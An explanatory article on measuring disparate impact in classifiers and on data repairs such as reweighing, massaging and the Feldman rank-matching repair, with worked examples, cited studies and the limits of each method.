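# Synthetic data and dataset repair for removing disparate impact from classifiers, and the limits of these methods

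## What disparate impact is and how a classifier acquires it

Disparate impact is a large difference in how often a selection procedure accepts people from different groups, when the procedure does not openly use group membership. The term comes from US employment law. Computer scientists adopted it for classifiers, which are programs that learn from past examples to sort new cases into categories such as "hire" and "reject".

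A classifier learns from a table of records, usually with one row per person. Most columns hold features, such as schooling, years of experience or a test score. One column holds the label, which is the outcome the classifier learns to predict. The positive label is the favourable outcome (a job, a loan, a good credit rating). The protected attribute is the group membership at issue, such as sex, race or age, and the table may or may not include it.

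Suppose a firm had 100 applicants, 40 women and 60 men, and hired 10 of the women and 30 of the men. The selection rate was 10/40 = 0.25 for women and 30/60 = 0.50 for men. A classifier trained to imitate the firm's decisions learns from data with this imbalance.

### Measuring the disparity

The disparate impact ratio divides the selection rate of the disadvantaged group by that of the advantaged group:

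$$\text{disparate impact ratio} = \frac{\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0)}{\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1)}$$

Here Ŷ = 1 is a positive decision, A = 0 is the disadvantaged group, and A = 1 is the advantaged group. For the firm, the ratio is 0.25/0.50 = 0.5, so a woman who applied was half as likely as a man to receive a positive decision.

The legal doctrine behind the ratio dates from the US Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971). Until 1965, the company employed Black workers at its Dan River power station in North Carolina only in the labor department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the other departments. When it dropped that policy, it began requiring a high school diploma to transfer out of the department, and it soon added aptitude tests for new employees. The Court of Appeals found no discriminatory purpose and so no violation. The Supreme Court reversed because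 the diploma and test requirements disqualified Black applicants at a substantially higher rate and nobody had shown that the requirements predicted job performance. White employees hired before the diploma rule had continued to do the work satisfactorily. Teaching American History's *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* reprints the central passage, which extends the Civil Rights Act to practices "fair in form but discriminatory in operation" and makes business necessity the test. An employer can therefore defend a disparity by showing that the requirement matters for the job.

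*Griggs* set no numerical threshold, but federal guidelines on hiring tests added one in 1978. Under this four-fifths rule, set out in the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's *Information on impact* (2010), a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The firm's ratio of 0.5 is well below this threshold. But this is a rule of thumb, so a smaller difference can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers. With 100 applicants, the firm's difference is about 2.5 standard errors, which would be unlikely to arise by chance. If the firm had instead hired one woman of four and three men of six, the ratio would also be 0.5 but would be very weak evidence of adverse impact.

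In *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) turned the rule into a formal definition, in which a dataset has disparate impact if the ratio is at most 0.8. Researchers have used 0.8 as a target since then, although the rule's standing in US law is now in doubt. The federal personnel office, OPM, has removed the guidelines from its regulations after the Justice Department called them unlawful in a June 2026 opinion.

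Many papers report a difference where the law uses a ratio. The demographic parity gap is

$$\text{demographic parity gap} = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1) - \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0)$$

which for the firm is 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25. A gap of zero is demographic parity. The two measures can disagree badly about how serious a disparity is. If an employer takes 1% of women and 2% of men, the ratio is still 0.5, but the gap is a single percentage point. And parity can come about in several ways. The firm could hire ten more women, or fifteen fewer men, or keep its 40 places and give 16 to women and 24 to men. To pass the four-fifths rule with 40 places it would need only 14 women and 26 men.

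None of these numbers depends on who was qualified. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, made this their main complaint against demographic parity. A firm could satisfy it by choosing carefully among the men and at random among the women. And if the groups really do differ in the outcome, even a perfect predictor violates parity. They proposed equalised odds instead, which requires equal selection rates among people with the same true outcome Y:

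$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0, Y=y) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, Y=y), \qquad y \in \{0,1\}$$

For y = 1, this means equal false negative rates, where the false negative rate is the share of truly positive people whom the classifier rejects. For y = 0, it means equal false positive rates. A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires only the condition for y = 1.

Suppose that 10 of the 40 women and 30 of the 60 men were qualified, and that the firm hired only those people. Both false negative rates are zero, so equalised odds holds, even though the ratio of women's to men's hiring rates is 0.5. If 20 of the women were qualified and the firm rejected half of them, the women's false negative rate would be 0.5 and the men's would still be zero, but the ratio would not change. Demographic parity cannot distinguish the two cases because the hiring records are identical. Equalised odds can, but only if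 we know who was qualified. If the only label available is the firm's own past decision, a classifier that copies those decisions perfectly has a measured false negative rate of zero for both sexes, even in the second case.

### Where the disparity comes from

Those two cases are also two of the four usual sources of disparity. The second is label bias, where the recorded outcomes are wrong more often for one group. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015) notes that data mining can inherit the prejudices of earlier decision-makers. A classifier trained on such labels learns to predict the recorded outcomes rather than the true ones, and Feldman and colleagues point out that some loss of measured accuracy may then be desirable.

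In the first case the labels are correct, but the base rates (the share of each group that has the positive label) differ. That difference can still reflect earlier disadvantage. Duke Power's diploma requirement correctly identified who had finished high school, but it also let whatever had kept people from finishing affect who was hired.

Proxies are permitted features that carry information about the protected attribute, and they are why deleting that attribute fails to remove disparate impact. Suppose the firm deletes the sex column, but 30 of the 40 women and 30 of the 60 men have had a career break of more than a year, and the firm had hired everyone without a break and nobody with one. A classifier trained without the sex column will learn the rule "no break, hire", which fits all 100 past decisions. It selects 10 women and 30 men, so the ratio is still 0.5. The career-break feature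 reproduces the whole disparity even though it is a poor predictor of sex, since half of the people with a break are men.

Deleting the career-break column as well may not help for long, because other columns can stand in for it. Prince and Schwarcz argue in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* that a system denied the intuitive proxies will find less intuitive ones. With enough features, dozens of individually harmless columns can together approximate the deleted one.

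The last source is scarce data on a group. The firm's records contain ten successful women. If the traits that distinguish strong applicants from weak ones differ between women and men, the classifier has to learn the traits that matter for women from those ten examples. Hardt and colleagues note that a classifier may then choose well in one group and badly in the other even when the acceptance rates match. More records might fix this problem, but they don't correct biased labels or remove proxies. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) built census datasets with over a million rows and found that larger datasets did not necessarily reduce the disparities.

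### Three places to intervene

A remedy can act on the data before training (pre-processing), on the training itself (in-processing) or on the finished classifier's outputs (post-processing). For example, the firm could give the records of hired women more weight, add a penalty to the training objective that grows with the gap between the sexes, or accept women at a lower score than men. The last option requires the firm to know each applicant's sex when it decides. Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi (2025), in *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness*, observe that researchers have concentrated on the training and output stages, and that work on the data has lacked standard evaluation tools.

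Changing the data is attractive mostly because an organization that releases a dataset may have no control over how others use it. A statistics office or a credit bureau may release data to hundreds of users whose models it will never see. It cannot alter their training code or adjust their thresholds, but it can alter the data once, before release. Feldman and colleagues consider a similar case, in which one party runs a decision algorithm that it wants to keep secret and another has to judge from the data alone whether the decisions could have disparate impact. If they could, the remedy is a repaired dataset on which any classifier may train. Changing the data also has a legal attraction. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem*, Cofone describes a bind in which decision-makers must ignore protected attributes to avoid disparate treatment (open discrimination) and must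 consider them to avoid disparate impact. He proposes modifying the training data instead of blocking columns.

All of this puts a heavy demand on the dataset, since its publisher wants a promise about classifiers that do not yet exist.

### The usual test datasets

Researchers try out these methods on a small set of public datasets, and four of them recur throughout the literature.

| Dataset | Records | Label | Usual protected attribute | Share with positive label |
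|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 | Income above $50,000 (US, 1994) | Sex or race | 23.9% |
| German Credit | 1,000 | Good or bad credit risk | Age or sex | 70.0% |
| COMPAS | 5,278 in the version that Oldfield and colleagues use | Reoffending within two years; not reoffending is the positive label | Race | 53.0% |
| ACSIncome | 1,664,500 | Income above $50,000 (US, 2018) | Sex, race or age | 36.9% |

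The news organisation ProPublica compiled the COMPAS dataset, which is named after a risk-scoring tool used in US criminal courts. A test set made from a third of German Credit contains only about 330 people, too few to measure a ratio precisely. Researchers often divide the people in German Credit into two groups at age 25, a cut-off that Kamiran and Calders chose in early work because it gave the largest disparity.

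Adult is the standard dataset, used in more than 300 fairness papers by 2021. Ding and colleagues traced it to a 1994 census survey and showed that its $50,000 threshold was at the 76th percentile of individual income overall, but at the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. Nearly all members of those groups therefore fall below the threshold, which makes their labels easy to predict. A logistic regression, a simple weighted-sum classifier, reaches 85% accuracy overall and 92.7% on women, although models more often do worse on disadvantaged groups. When Ding and colleagues moved the threshold to about $25,000, near the median income of the time, removing the disparity reduced accuracy a good deal more. Results from Adult alone may therefore understate how much accuracy the methods lose. Ding and colleagues built ACSIncome as a replacement, from a survey of millions of households,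 and *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) gives it particular weight for that reason.

Accuracy is the share of decisions that match the label. It needs a baseline for comparison, because a classifier that rejects everybody is right 76% of the time on Adult and 63% on ACSIncome, with a demographic parity gap of zero. The other common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Most classifiers produce a score and accept everyone above a threshold, and AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Selection rates depend on the threshold but AUROC does not, so a classifier with a good AUROC can have almost any disparate impact ratio.

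### Disparity in the labels and disparity in the decisions

The ratio can be computed for the labels in a dataset or for the decisions of a classifier, and the two results can differ. The labels in the firm's records have a ratio of 0.5. If those records held nothing informative except sex, or a perfect proxy for it, a classifier would score every man 0.50 and every woman 0.25. A threshold of 0.4 would then accept all 60 men and no women, a ratio of 0, and a threshold of 0.2 would accept everyone, a ratio of 1.

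Confusing the ratio in a dataset's labels with the ratio in a classifier's predictions leads to wrong conclusions about methods. Oldfield and colleagues measured the ratio in the labels of three datasets and found 0.360 for Adult, 0.788 for COMPAS and 0.897 for German Credit. They then applied several repairs and measured again. Reweighing, which weights records so that group and label become independent, brought all three ratios to 1.000 by construction. A tool that implements the repair of Feldman and colleagues left all three unchanged, which Oldfield and colleagues took as a sign that the repair is too weak on its own. But that repair edits only features, and the dataset's ratio depends only on labels and group membership, so the ratio could not have changed however well the repair worked. To judge the repair, one has to train a classifier on the repaired features and compare how often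 it selects members of each group.

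## Changing weights, labels and samples

Some of the earliest data repairs change the link between group and label without changing the features. *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) describes three. Massaging changes some of the labels, reweighing gives records different weights, and sampling copies some records and drops others. Each brings the demographic parity gap in the training labels to zero. Each also keeps the overall share of positive labels the same, because the number of places a firm has to fill, for example, doesn't change. The user then trains an ordinary classifier on the repaired data, hoping that balanced labels will lead to balanced decisions.

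### Balancing the labels

Massaging starts with a ranker, a preliminary model that scores each person's chance of a positive label. The method lists the rejected women from the highest score down and the hired men from the lowest score up. It relabels the first woman as hired and the first man as rejected, then moves to the next pair, and stops when the gap is gone. The number of pairs is

$$M = \text{gap} \times \frac{n_{\text{women}} \times n_{\text{men}}}{n}$$

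For the firm with 100 applicants, this is 0.25 × 40 × 60 / 100 = 6. Six women gain a positive label and six men lose one, which leaves 16 of 40 women and 24 of 60 men with positive labels, a rate of 0.4 for each. Kamiran and Calders prove that no smaller number of changes closes the gap while keeping the 40 positive labels. They choose people near the boundary because the ranker's predictions are least certain there, so changing those labels should reduce accuracy the least. In their ten-person example, the chosen pair is a rejected woman with a score of 40% and a hired man with a score of 69%. But the ranker is trained on the firm's past decisions. If the firm penalised career breaks, the ranker will also put women with a break low on the promotion list.

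Reweighing leaves the labels as they are and multiplies each record's contribution to training by a weight that depends on the person's group s and label y:

$$W(s,y) = \frac{P(s)\,P(y)}{P(s,y)}$$

The numerator is how often that group and label would occur together if they were independent, and the denominator is how often they do in the data.

| Applicants | Records | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
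| Hired women | 10 | 0.16 / 0.10 = 1.6 | 16 |
| Rejected women | 30 | 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.8 | 24 |
| Hired men | 30 | 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.8 | 24 |
| Rejected men | 30 | 0.36 / 0.30 = 1.2 | 36 |

Both weighted hiring rates are 0.4. During training, an error on a hired woman now counts twice as much as an error on a hired man.

Sampling is meant for learning algorithms that cannot use weights. It copies and drops records until the four cells contain 16, 24, 24 and 36 people. Uniform sampling picks the records at random. Preferential sampling again uses a ranker, and picks the records closest to the decision boundary. It copies the six lowest-scoring hired women and the six highest-scoring rejected men, and drops the six highest-scoring rejected women and the six lowest-scoring hired men.

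Massaging produces the same four totals, so the methods differ only in which people fill the cells, but that seems to matter. On Adult, Kamiran and Calders got better combinations of accuracy and parity from massaging and preferential sampling, which mainly change the close cases, than from reweighing and uniform sampling. With a decision tree, preferential sampling cut the gap from 16.5 to 3.3 percentage points on unaltered test records, while accuracy fell from 86.1% to 84.3%. Deleting the sex column had left the gap at 16.7 points. Later researchers nonetheless test reweighing most often. *Where to Intervene?* (2026), a benchmark on privacy-protected synthetic data, found it the steadiest of three pre-processing methods, but the three did not include massaging or preferential sampling.

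### Why balanced labels can leave the disparity in place

In the earlier case, the rule "no break, hire" fits all 100 of the firm's decisions, so it still makes no errors when some records count 1.6 times and others 0.8 times. A learner that minimizes weighted error therefore returns the same rule as before. The rule achieves parity in the weighted data, where it selects 16 of 40 women and 24 of 60 men by weight. But new applicants have no weights, so if career breaks are as common among them as before, the disparate impact ratio is still 0.5.

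Massaging does no better here. If career breaks are the only feature, the six promoted women come from the 30 women with a break, and the six demoted men from the 30 men without one. Of the 40 people without a break, 34 now have a positive label, and of the 60 with a break, 6 do. The majority label in each category is unchanged, so a classifier that predicts the majority label hires exactly as before. This is consistent with Kamiran and Calders's finding that their repairs worked better with "unstable" classifiers, which follow individual records closely. They tested this with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each person the majority label among the k most similar records. As k rose from 1 to 19, accuracy and the parity gap both rose.

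Weights do have an effect when the features leave some doubt about the label, and the size of the effect is easy to work out. Write a person's chance of a positive label as odds, the probability divided by its complement. Reweighing multiplies the odds of everyone in group s by the same number:

$$\frac{W(s,1)}{W(s,0)} = \frac{\text{overall odds of a positive label}}{\text{odds of a positive label in group } s}$$

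For the firm, the multiplier is 2 for women and 2/3 for men. If a woman's features gave her a 0.4 chance of being hired, her odds rise from 2/3 to 4/3, which is a chance of 0.57. So a classifier that knows each applicant's sex and accepts anyone who scores above 0.5 after reweighing behaves like the original classifier with a threshold of 1/3 for women and 0.6 for men. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) proves the general rule for any process that makes some combinations of group and label more or less common without regard to the features.

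Multiplying odds of zero or infinity leaves them unchanged, which is why reweighing had no effect in the career-break example. Similarly, Blum and Stangl (2019) note in *Recovering from Biased Data* that removing some of one group's positive records does not change the best classifier if the features determine the labels exactly. At the other extreme, if the features held no information except sex, reweighing would give every applicant a score of 0.4, and any threshold would treat women and men alike. Real datasets fall between these extremes, and reweighing has less effect the better the features predict the label.

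Reweighing doesn't remove proxies either. Suppose the firm's records include height, which was unrelated to its decisions among the women and among the men. After reweighing, the women are still shorter on average than the men, so a classifier can still use height to guess who is a woman.

Weighting the training data can have little lasting effect on a large neural network, because the network can fit every training label, even when the labels are noisy. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018), Byrd and Lipton trained standard networks with weight ratios between the classes of up to 256 to 1. The weights had a strong effect early in training, but after enough passes through the data most of the networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones. Xu, Ye and Ruan explained this theoretically in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*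 (2021). Once a model can separate the training classes, further training pushes its boundary towards a position that depends on the margin (the distance between the boundary and the nearest records), and the influence of the weights fades. An L2 penalty, which keeps the network's parameters small, restores some of the effect. If an organisation publishes a weighted dataset, whether the weights have any effect may therefore depend on a penalty setting that somebody else chooses.

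### When the weights correct an error

Whether an unchanged disparity is a failure depends on how the records came about. Suppose 60 women and 60 men applied to the firm, 30 of each were qualified, and a skills test identifies qualified people perfectly. If the records of 20 qualified women then went missing, the firm would be left with its 100 records: 40 women, 10 of them qualified, and 60 men, 30 of them qualified. The correct rule, "hire whoever passes", would hire 25% of the women and 50% of the men in these records, but half of each group among the actual applicants. Favier and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever this kind of selection bias affects a group, and that it must happen when the bias works against one group but not the other, unless the features carry no information about the label. Forcing the gap to zero on the damaged records would then move the classifier away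 from the correct rule.

Now suppose that no records are missing, that 20 of the 40 women were qualified, and that the firm rejected half of those 20 at random. A classifier that uses both sex and the test result gives women who passed a score of 0.5, exactly on the threshold. With one more wrongful rejection in the data, it would reject them all. Reweighing doubles their odds, which raises the score to 0.67. The classifier then hires all 20 qualified women along with the 30 qualified men, which completely corrects the firm's error.

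Blum and Stangl worked out when this sort of recovery is possible, assuming that the two groups have the same true base rate and that even the best classifier makes errors at the same rate in both. Reweighting then recovers the best classifier if the disadvantaged group's positive records are under-represented, or if some of them are wrongly labelled negative. It can fail if both sampling and labelling are biased. For example, if a quarter of each sex is qualified, 60 of 240 women are. If two-thirds of the unqualified women's records are missing and half of the qualified women are wrongly labelled negative, the data contain 120 women, 30 of them labelled positive. That is 25%, the same as for men, so every weight equals 1 and reweighting corrects nothing. They also found that requiring equal opportunity during training can recover the best classifier even with both biases, if the labels are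 not too noisy and the advantaged group is large enough.

Blum and Stangl would count each hired woman three times and leave the men's weights unchanged, while Kamiran and Calders produce the same threefold shift between the sexes by doubling the women's odds and cutting the men's by a third. If the firm's only error was to reject qualified women, there was no reason to lower the men's scores. In *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019), Jiang and Nachum treat recorded labels as a distorted version of unknown true labels, and prove that training with suitable weights gives an unbiased classifier. Their proof, like Blum and Stangl's, depends on an assumption about how the distortion arose, and the dataset alone usually cannot confirm that assumption.

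### The cost when the labels are accurate

If the labels are right and the base rates really differ, reweighing introduces errors. In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) measured how many errors it introduces and whom they affect. They simulated a medical condition, so a positive label means a person has it and a false negative is a missed case. Prevalence was always about 10% in group B and was 7%, 10% or 13.5% in group A, which made up either 20% or 50% of the population, giving six scenarios. They repeated the simulation 3,000 times with 10,000 records per scenario. Each time they trained six kinds of classifier, from logistic regression to a small neural network, with and without Kamiran and Calders' weights, and tested them on held-out records.

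The worst result came when the minority had the higher prevalence. With logistic regression, the minority's false negative rate rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members of the group. The difference between the two groups' false negative rates narrowed, but 74% of the narrowing came from missing more of the minority's cases and the rest from missing fewer of the majority's. Across the six classifiers, the minority's rate rose by between 3.9 and 6.2 points. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points in every condition, so anybody who checked only accuracy and parity would have seen an improvement with no drawback.

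The minority loses most because reweighing changes its odds more. The overall rate in a dataset is close to the majority's rate, so the minority's rate has further to move. By Ionescu and colleagues' formula, reweighing multiplied the odds of the higher-prevalence group by about 0.77 when it was the minority, but by about 0.93 when it was the majority, and in the latter case its false negative rate rose by only 2 points. Where group A had the higher prevalence, the demographic parity gap fell only by about half, from 4.1 to 2.1 points, as one would expect when the features predict the condition very well (the logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.96).

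When the minority had the higher prevalence, the decision tree's false negative rate was almost the same in both groups before reweighing. Afterwards it was 4.3 points higher for the minority than for the majority, so reweighing had created the kind of disparity that people often use it to remove.

Ionescu and colleagues stress that all of this assumes accurate labels. Their main example of how inaccurate labels can reverse the conclusion is postpartum depression. Clinics are less likely to screen or treat women from racial and ethnic minorities, so the records may miss many of their cases and make the condition look rarer among them than it is. Reweighing then raises the predicted risk for these women, which may help identify some of the missed cases.

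But that happens only if the under-recording is large enough to pull the group's recorded prevalence below the overall rate. If 16% of a minority have a condition, the records show 12%, and the overall recorded rate is 10%, the weights still lower the group's predicted risk and add to the harm. Even when the weights move predictions in the right direction, they move them towards the overall recorded rate, which is correct only by luck unless the groups' true rates are equal. Researchers disagree about whether the true prevalence of postpartum depression differs by race and ethnicity, so a hospital could not tell from its own records whether reweighing would help or harm.

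The simulation also left out proxies for group membership. The other three features were independent of group, so a classifier could tell the groups apart only by the group column. Hospitals often remove race from their models, and the weights could then have a different effect.

### Learning the weights from the features or the model

Kamiran and Calders' weights depend only on four counts, not on the features or the classifier. Newer methods use one or the other. FairWASP, which the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes, searches for whole-number weights that meet a demographic parity constraint while keeping the dataset close to the original in Wasserstein distance. This distance measures how far the records would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. A whole-number weight means dropping a record or including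 it one or more times, so the result is an ordinary dataset that any learner can use.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *IFFair*, choose weights record by record. They first train an ordinary classifier and then use influence functions, which estimate how a trained model would change if one record were absent, without retraining it. For a record z and a group a, they compute

$$I_a(z) = \sum_{j \in a} \nabla L(z_j)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

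Here L is the loss (the training penalty for a wrong prediction), ∇L(z) is the gradient of record z's loss with respect to the model's parameters, and H describes the curvature of the average loss. The result estimates, up to a scale factor, how group a's total loss would change if z were removed. A record is suspect if removing it would lower the disadvantaged group's loss and raise the advantaged group's. One version, IFFair-Uniform, gives all suspect records the same reduced weight. The other, IFFair-Diverse, selects records by the difference between their influences on the two groups' losses. It gives each selected record its own weight between 0 and 1, removing as little total weight as possible while meeting limits on fairness and accuracy.

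Yang and colleagues tested both versions with logistic regression on seven datasets and four fairness measures, 28 cases in all. The disparity fell by more than half in 17 cases with the uniform weights and in 19 with the individual ones. The method also beat other pre-processing methods in 254 of 304 comparisons. But the tables give one value per case, with no error bars. The size of the improvement also varies widely. On a two-layer neural network, the individual weights cut the demographic parity gap from 0.160 to 0.084 on COMPAS but only from 0.193 to 0.173 on Adult, with accuracy almost unchanged on both.

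The same experiment included a simpler scheme that weights each record in inverse proportion to the size of its group-and-label cell. On the same network, this scheme did better than IFFair on COMPAS, with a gap of 0.037, but it increased the gap on four of the seven datasets, including Adult. Its weights make group and label independent, as Kamiran and Calders' do, but they also set the weighted share of positive labels to 50%. On Adult, where only 24% of labels are positive, this raises everyone's scores. Two sets of weights can balance the labels equally well and still lead to quite different decisions.

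Saini, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation*, kept one weight for each combination of group and label but searched for good values with a genetic algorithm. It starts with 20 random sets of weights between 0 and 2, trains a model with each, and favours the sets that give the best combinations of predictive performance and fairness. It then mixes and mutates those sets for 50 generations. The researchers compared the evolved weights with equal weights and with Kamiran and Calders' formula, using random forests (collections of decision trees) on 11 datasets with 20 repetitions each. The evolved weights gave significantly better trade-offs than both alternatives on 10 datasets when the goals were accuracy and demographic parity, but on only two when the goals were accuracy and similar false negative rates. The formula's weights did not differ significantly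 from equal weights on either fairness measure.

The comparison somewhat favours the search. Saini and colleagues trained 1,000 models with each method and scored each method on the range of trade-offs its models covered. The evolved models had many different weights, but the other two methods' models differed only in their random seeds, so they had little chance to cover a range.

Saini and colleagues also suspect that demographic parity is easy for a search to optimize because a model can approach it by making outcomes worse. In their example, group A has two people and group B has four. At first the model accepts nobody from A and three people from B, a gap of 0.75. After reweighting, it still accepts nobody from A and accepts only one person from B. The gap falls to 0.25 and accuracy stays at four out of six, but one of the two people it newly rejects was truly positive.

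## Changing feature values so that groups look alike

Reweighing leaves proxies in place because it does not change the features. The repair by Feldman and colleagues, known in later benchmarks as the disparate impact remover, keeps the labels and changes each feature until it has the same distribution in every group. If the features carry no information about group membership and the classifier has no other inputs, it will select every group at the same rate whatever rule it learns.

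### Matching ranks across groups

The repair starts from a person's rank within their own group. A woman who outscored 90% of the women gets the score at the 90th percentile of a common distribution, and so does a man who outscored 90% of the men. Write F_a(x) for the share of group a with a value of x or less, and F_a⁻¹(u) for the value at rank u in that group. The repaired value is

$$x' = F_M^{-1}\big(F_a(x)\big), \qquad F_M^{-1}(u) = \operatorname{median}_a F_a^{-1}(u)$$

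At each rank, the common distribution M takes the median of the groups' values, which is the midpoint when there are two groups. Feldman and colleagues prove that no other distribution has a smaller total Wasserstein distance to the groups, so in that sense the repair changes the values as little as possible.

In the paper's invented example, men's test scores have a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 50, and women's have a mean of 550 and a standard deviation of 100. The repaired scale has a mean of 475 and a standard deviation of 75. A man with 500 and a woman with 750 are both two standard deviations above the mean for their sex, so both get 475 + 2 × 75 = 625. (On a normal curve this is about the 98th percentile, though the paper gives the 95th.) An employer who accepted every original score above 600 would take 31% of the women and almost none of the men. On the repaired scale,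 the same threshold accepts about 5% of each.

The repair keeps the order of scores within each sex but not between the sexes. If a woman scored 500, the same as the man, the repair lowers her score to 437.5 and raises his to 625 because of their sex. If the test was biased against men, this may correct the bias, but if it measured ability accurately, the employer has lost good information.

Feldman and colleagues point out that real selection practices resemble this. Texas ranks students within each high school and admits the top tenth of every class to its state university, and the school a student attended correlates with race. They also note that a remedy for disparate impact can itself create legal trouble. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), an employer discarded the results of a promotion exam because of their disparate impact, and the US Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment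 of the majority group.

The formula works only if people's values differ, because people with the same value have the same rank. In practice, Feldman and colleagues divide each group into as many rank buckets as the smallest group has members, and combine the groups' values bucket by bucket. This can succeed where reweighing failed. In the earlier career-break example, 30 of the 40 women and 30 of the 60 men had had a break, and the firm hired exactly the people without one. Code "no break" as 1 and "break" as 0:

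- The top quarter of each sex has the value 1 and keeps it.
- In the next quarter the women have 0 and the men have 1, so everyone gets 0.5.
- The bottom half of each sex has the value 0 and keeps it.

Of the 25 people who now have 0.5, the firm hired the 15 men and rejected the 10 women. A classifier that predicts the majority label accepts all 25. In total it selects 20 of the 40 women and 30 of the 60 men, a disparate impact ratio of 1, and its predictions differ from the firm's decisions in ten of the 100 cases. But the choice of which ten women to move up from 0 to 0.5 is arbitrary, because nothing in the records distinguishes them from the twenty who stayed at 0.

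Feldman and colleagues deleted features with no natural order, such as occupation, because they cannot be ranked. This restriction may matter in practice. *Where to Intervene?* found the repair consistently less effective than reweighing on privacy-protected synthetic data, and attributed this to standard data preparation that did not meet the repair's requirements.

### Repairing part of the way

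A full repair may cost too much accuracy, so Feldman and colleagues also define partial repairs, whose strength λ runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (full repair). The geometric version moves each value a fraction λ of the distance to its fully repaired value:

$$x'_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,x + \lambda\,F_M^{-1}\big(F_a(x)\big)$$

At λ = 0.5, the man with 500 gets 562.5 and the woman with 750 gets 687.5.

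The combinatorial version moves a value toward the median by counting places in the sorted list of group values, ignoring the distances between them. Suppose five groups have 90th-percentile values of 400, 410, 420, 600 and 900. The median, 420, is two places below 900, so a half repair moves a person with 900 down one place, to 600. The geometric half repair would give 660, a value that none of the groups had at that percentile. Staying with existing values is useful for features such as the number of previous jobs, where a fraction makes no sense. However, the combinatorial repair can reverse the order of two people in the same group, which the geometric repair never does.

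### What the first tests found

Feldman and colleagues tested the repair on Adult, with sex as the protected attribute, on German Credit, split at age 25, and on the records of the 118 firefighters who took the exams in the *Ricci* case. They made 21 versions of each dataset: the original and, for each of the two kinds of partial repair, ten versions with strengths from 0.1 to 1. They classified the firefighters by the original pass mark of 70%. For the other datasets they trained a support vector machine, a classifier that separates positive from negative records by the widest margin it can. They measured its utility as the average of its accuracies on positive and negative records, so guessing scores 50%.

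All three datasets started with a ratio below 0.8, and the repair could bring all three above it. Utility fell as the ratio rose, but by very different amounts across the datasets. On Adult, a full repair lowered it from about 74% to 72%. On German Credit, it fell from about 72% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. That drop is far too large to be chance, even on such a small test set. Feldman and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the labels in the two datasets. Some partly repaired versions had a ratio above 1, so the classifier favoured the previously disadvantaged group. The geometric and combinatorial repairs produced similar curves.

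They also repaired Adult for sex and race together by ranking people within each of the four combined groups. The loss of utility was close to the larger of the losses from repairing for sex alone and for race alone, rather than their sum. They credit this partly to the size of Adult, which leaves enough people in each combined group. On German Credit, some of the combined groups would be tiny.

At any given level of fairness, the repaired data gave better accuracy than three earlier methods on the Adult and German Credit datasets. The repair may not account for all of that improvement. Even on unrepaired data, Feldman and colleagues' logistic regression was much fairer and more accurate than the one in the earlier comparison, perhaps because they had weighted the positive and negative labels equally.

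### Features that reveal the group only in combination

The proof that a full repair hides group membership covers only a single feature. Feldman and colleagues repair several features one at a time, which can leave group membership completely predictable. Suppose a dataset has two binary features, and each is 1 for half of each group. The two features are always equal in one group and always different in the other. The repair changes nothing, because each feature already has the same distribution in both groups. Yet a classifier that accepts people whose two features are equal would accept everyone in one group and nobody in the other.

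Del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues (2018), in *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory*, repair all the features jointly. (Later papers usually cite the published version, by Gordaliza, Del Barrio and colleagues (2019).) Their method treats each person as a point whose coordinates are the person's features. It matches the points of one group with those of the other so that the total squared distance is as small as possible, which is an optimal transport problem. It then moves both members of each matched pair to the same place between them:

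$$x' = \pi_0 x_0 + \pi_1 x_1$$

where π₀ and π₁ are the two groups' shares of the population. With 40 women and 60 men, a woman moves 60% of the way towards her match and a man moves 40% of the way towards his. The result is the Wasserstein barycentre, a kind of average of the two distributions. With a single feature, the cheapest matching pairs people of equal rank, so the quantile repair is a special case.

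In the coin-flip example, one group occupies the points (0,0) and (1,1), and the other occupies (0,1) and (1,0). If the groups are of equal size, one of the matchings with the smallest total distance pairs (0,0) with (0,1), and (1,1) with (1,0). Moving each pair to its midpoint puts both groups at (0, 0.5) and (1, 0.5). The groups now look the same, but the second feature is 0.5 for everyone, so any useful information it held is lost.

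Del Barrio and colleagues also explain why the barycentre is a sensible target. Suppose that, within each group, the chance of a positive label changes by at most K when the features move by one unit. The best classifier on the repaired data then has an error rate that exceeds that of the best classifier on the original data, including the protected attribute, by at most

$$K\sqrt{8\,(\pi_0 d_0^2 + \pi_1 d_1^2)}$$

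Here d₀ and d₁ are the 2-Wasserstein distances from each group's original distribution to the common one. The barycentre is the common distribution that minimises this bound. Because this is only an upper bound, another common distribution could do better on a particular dataset.

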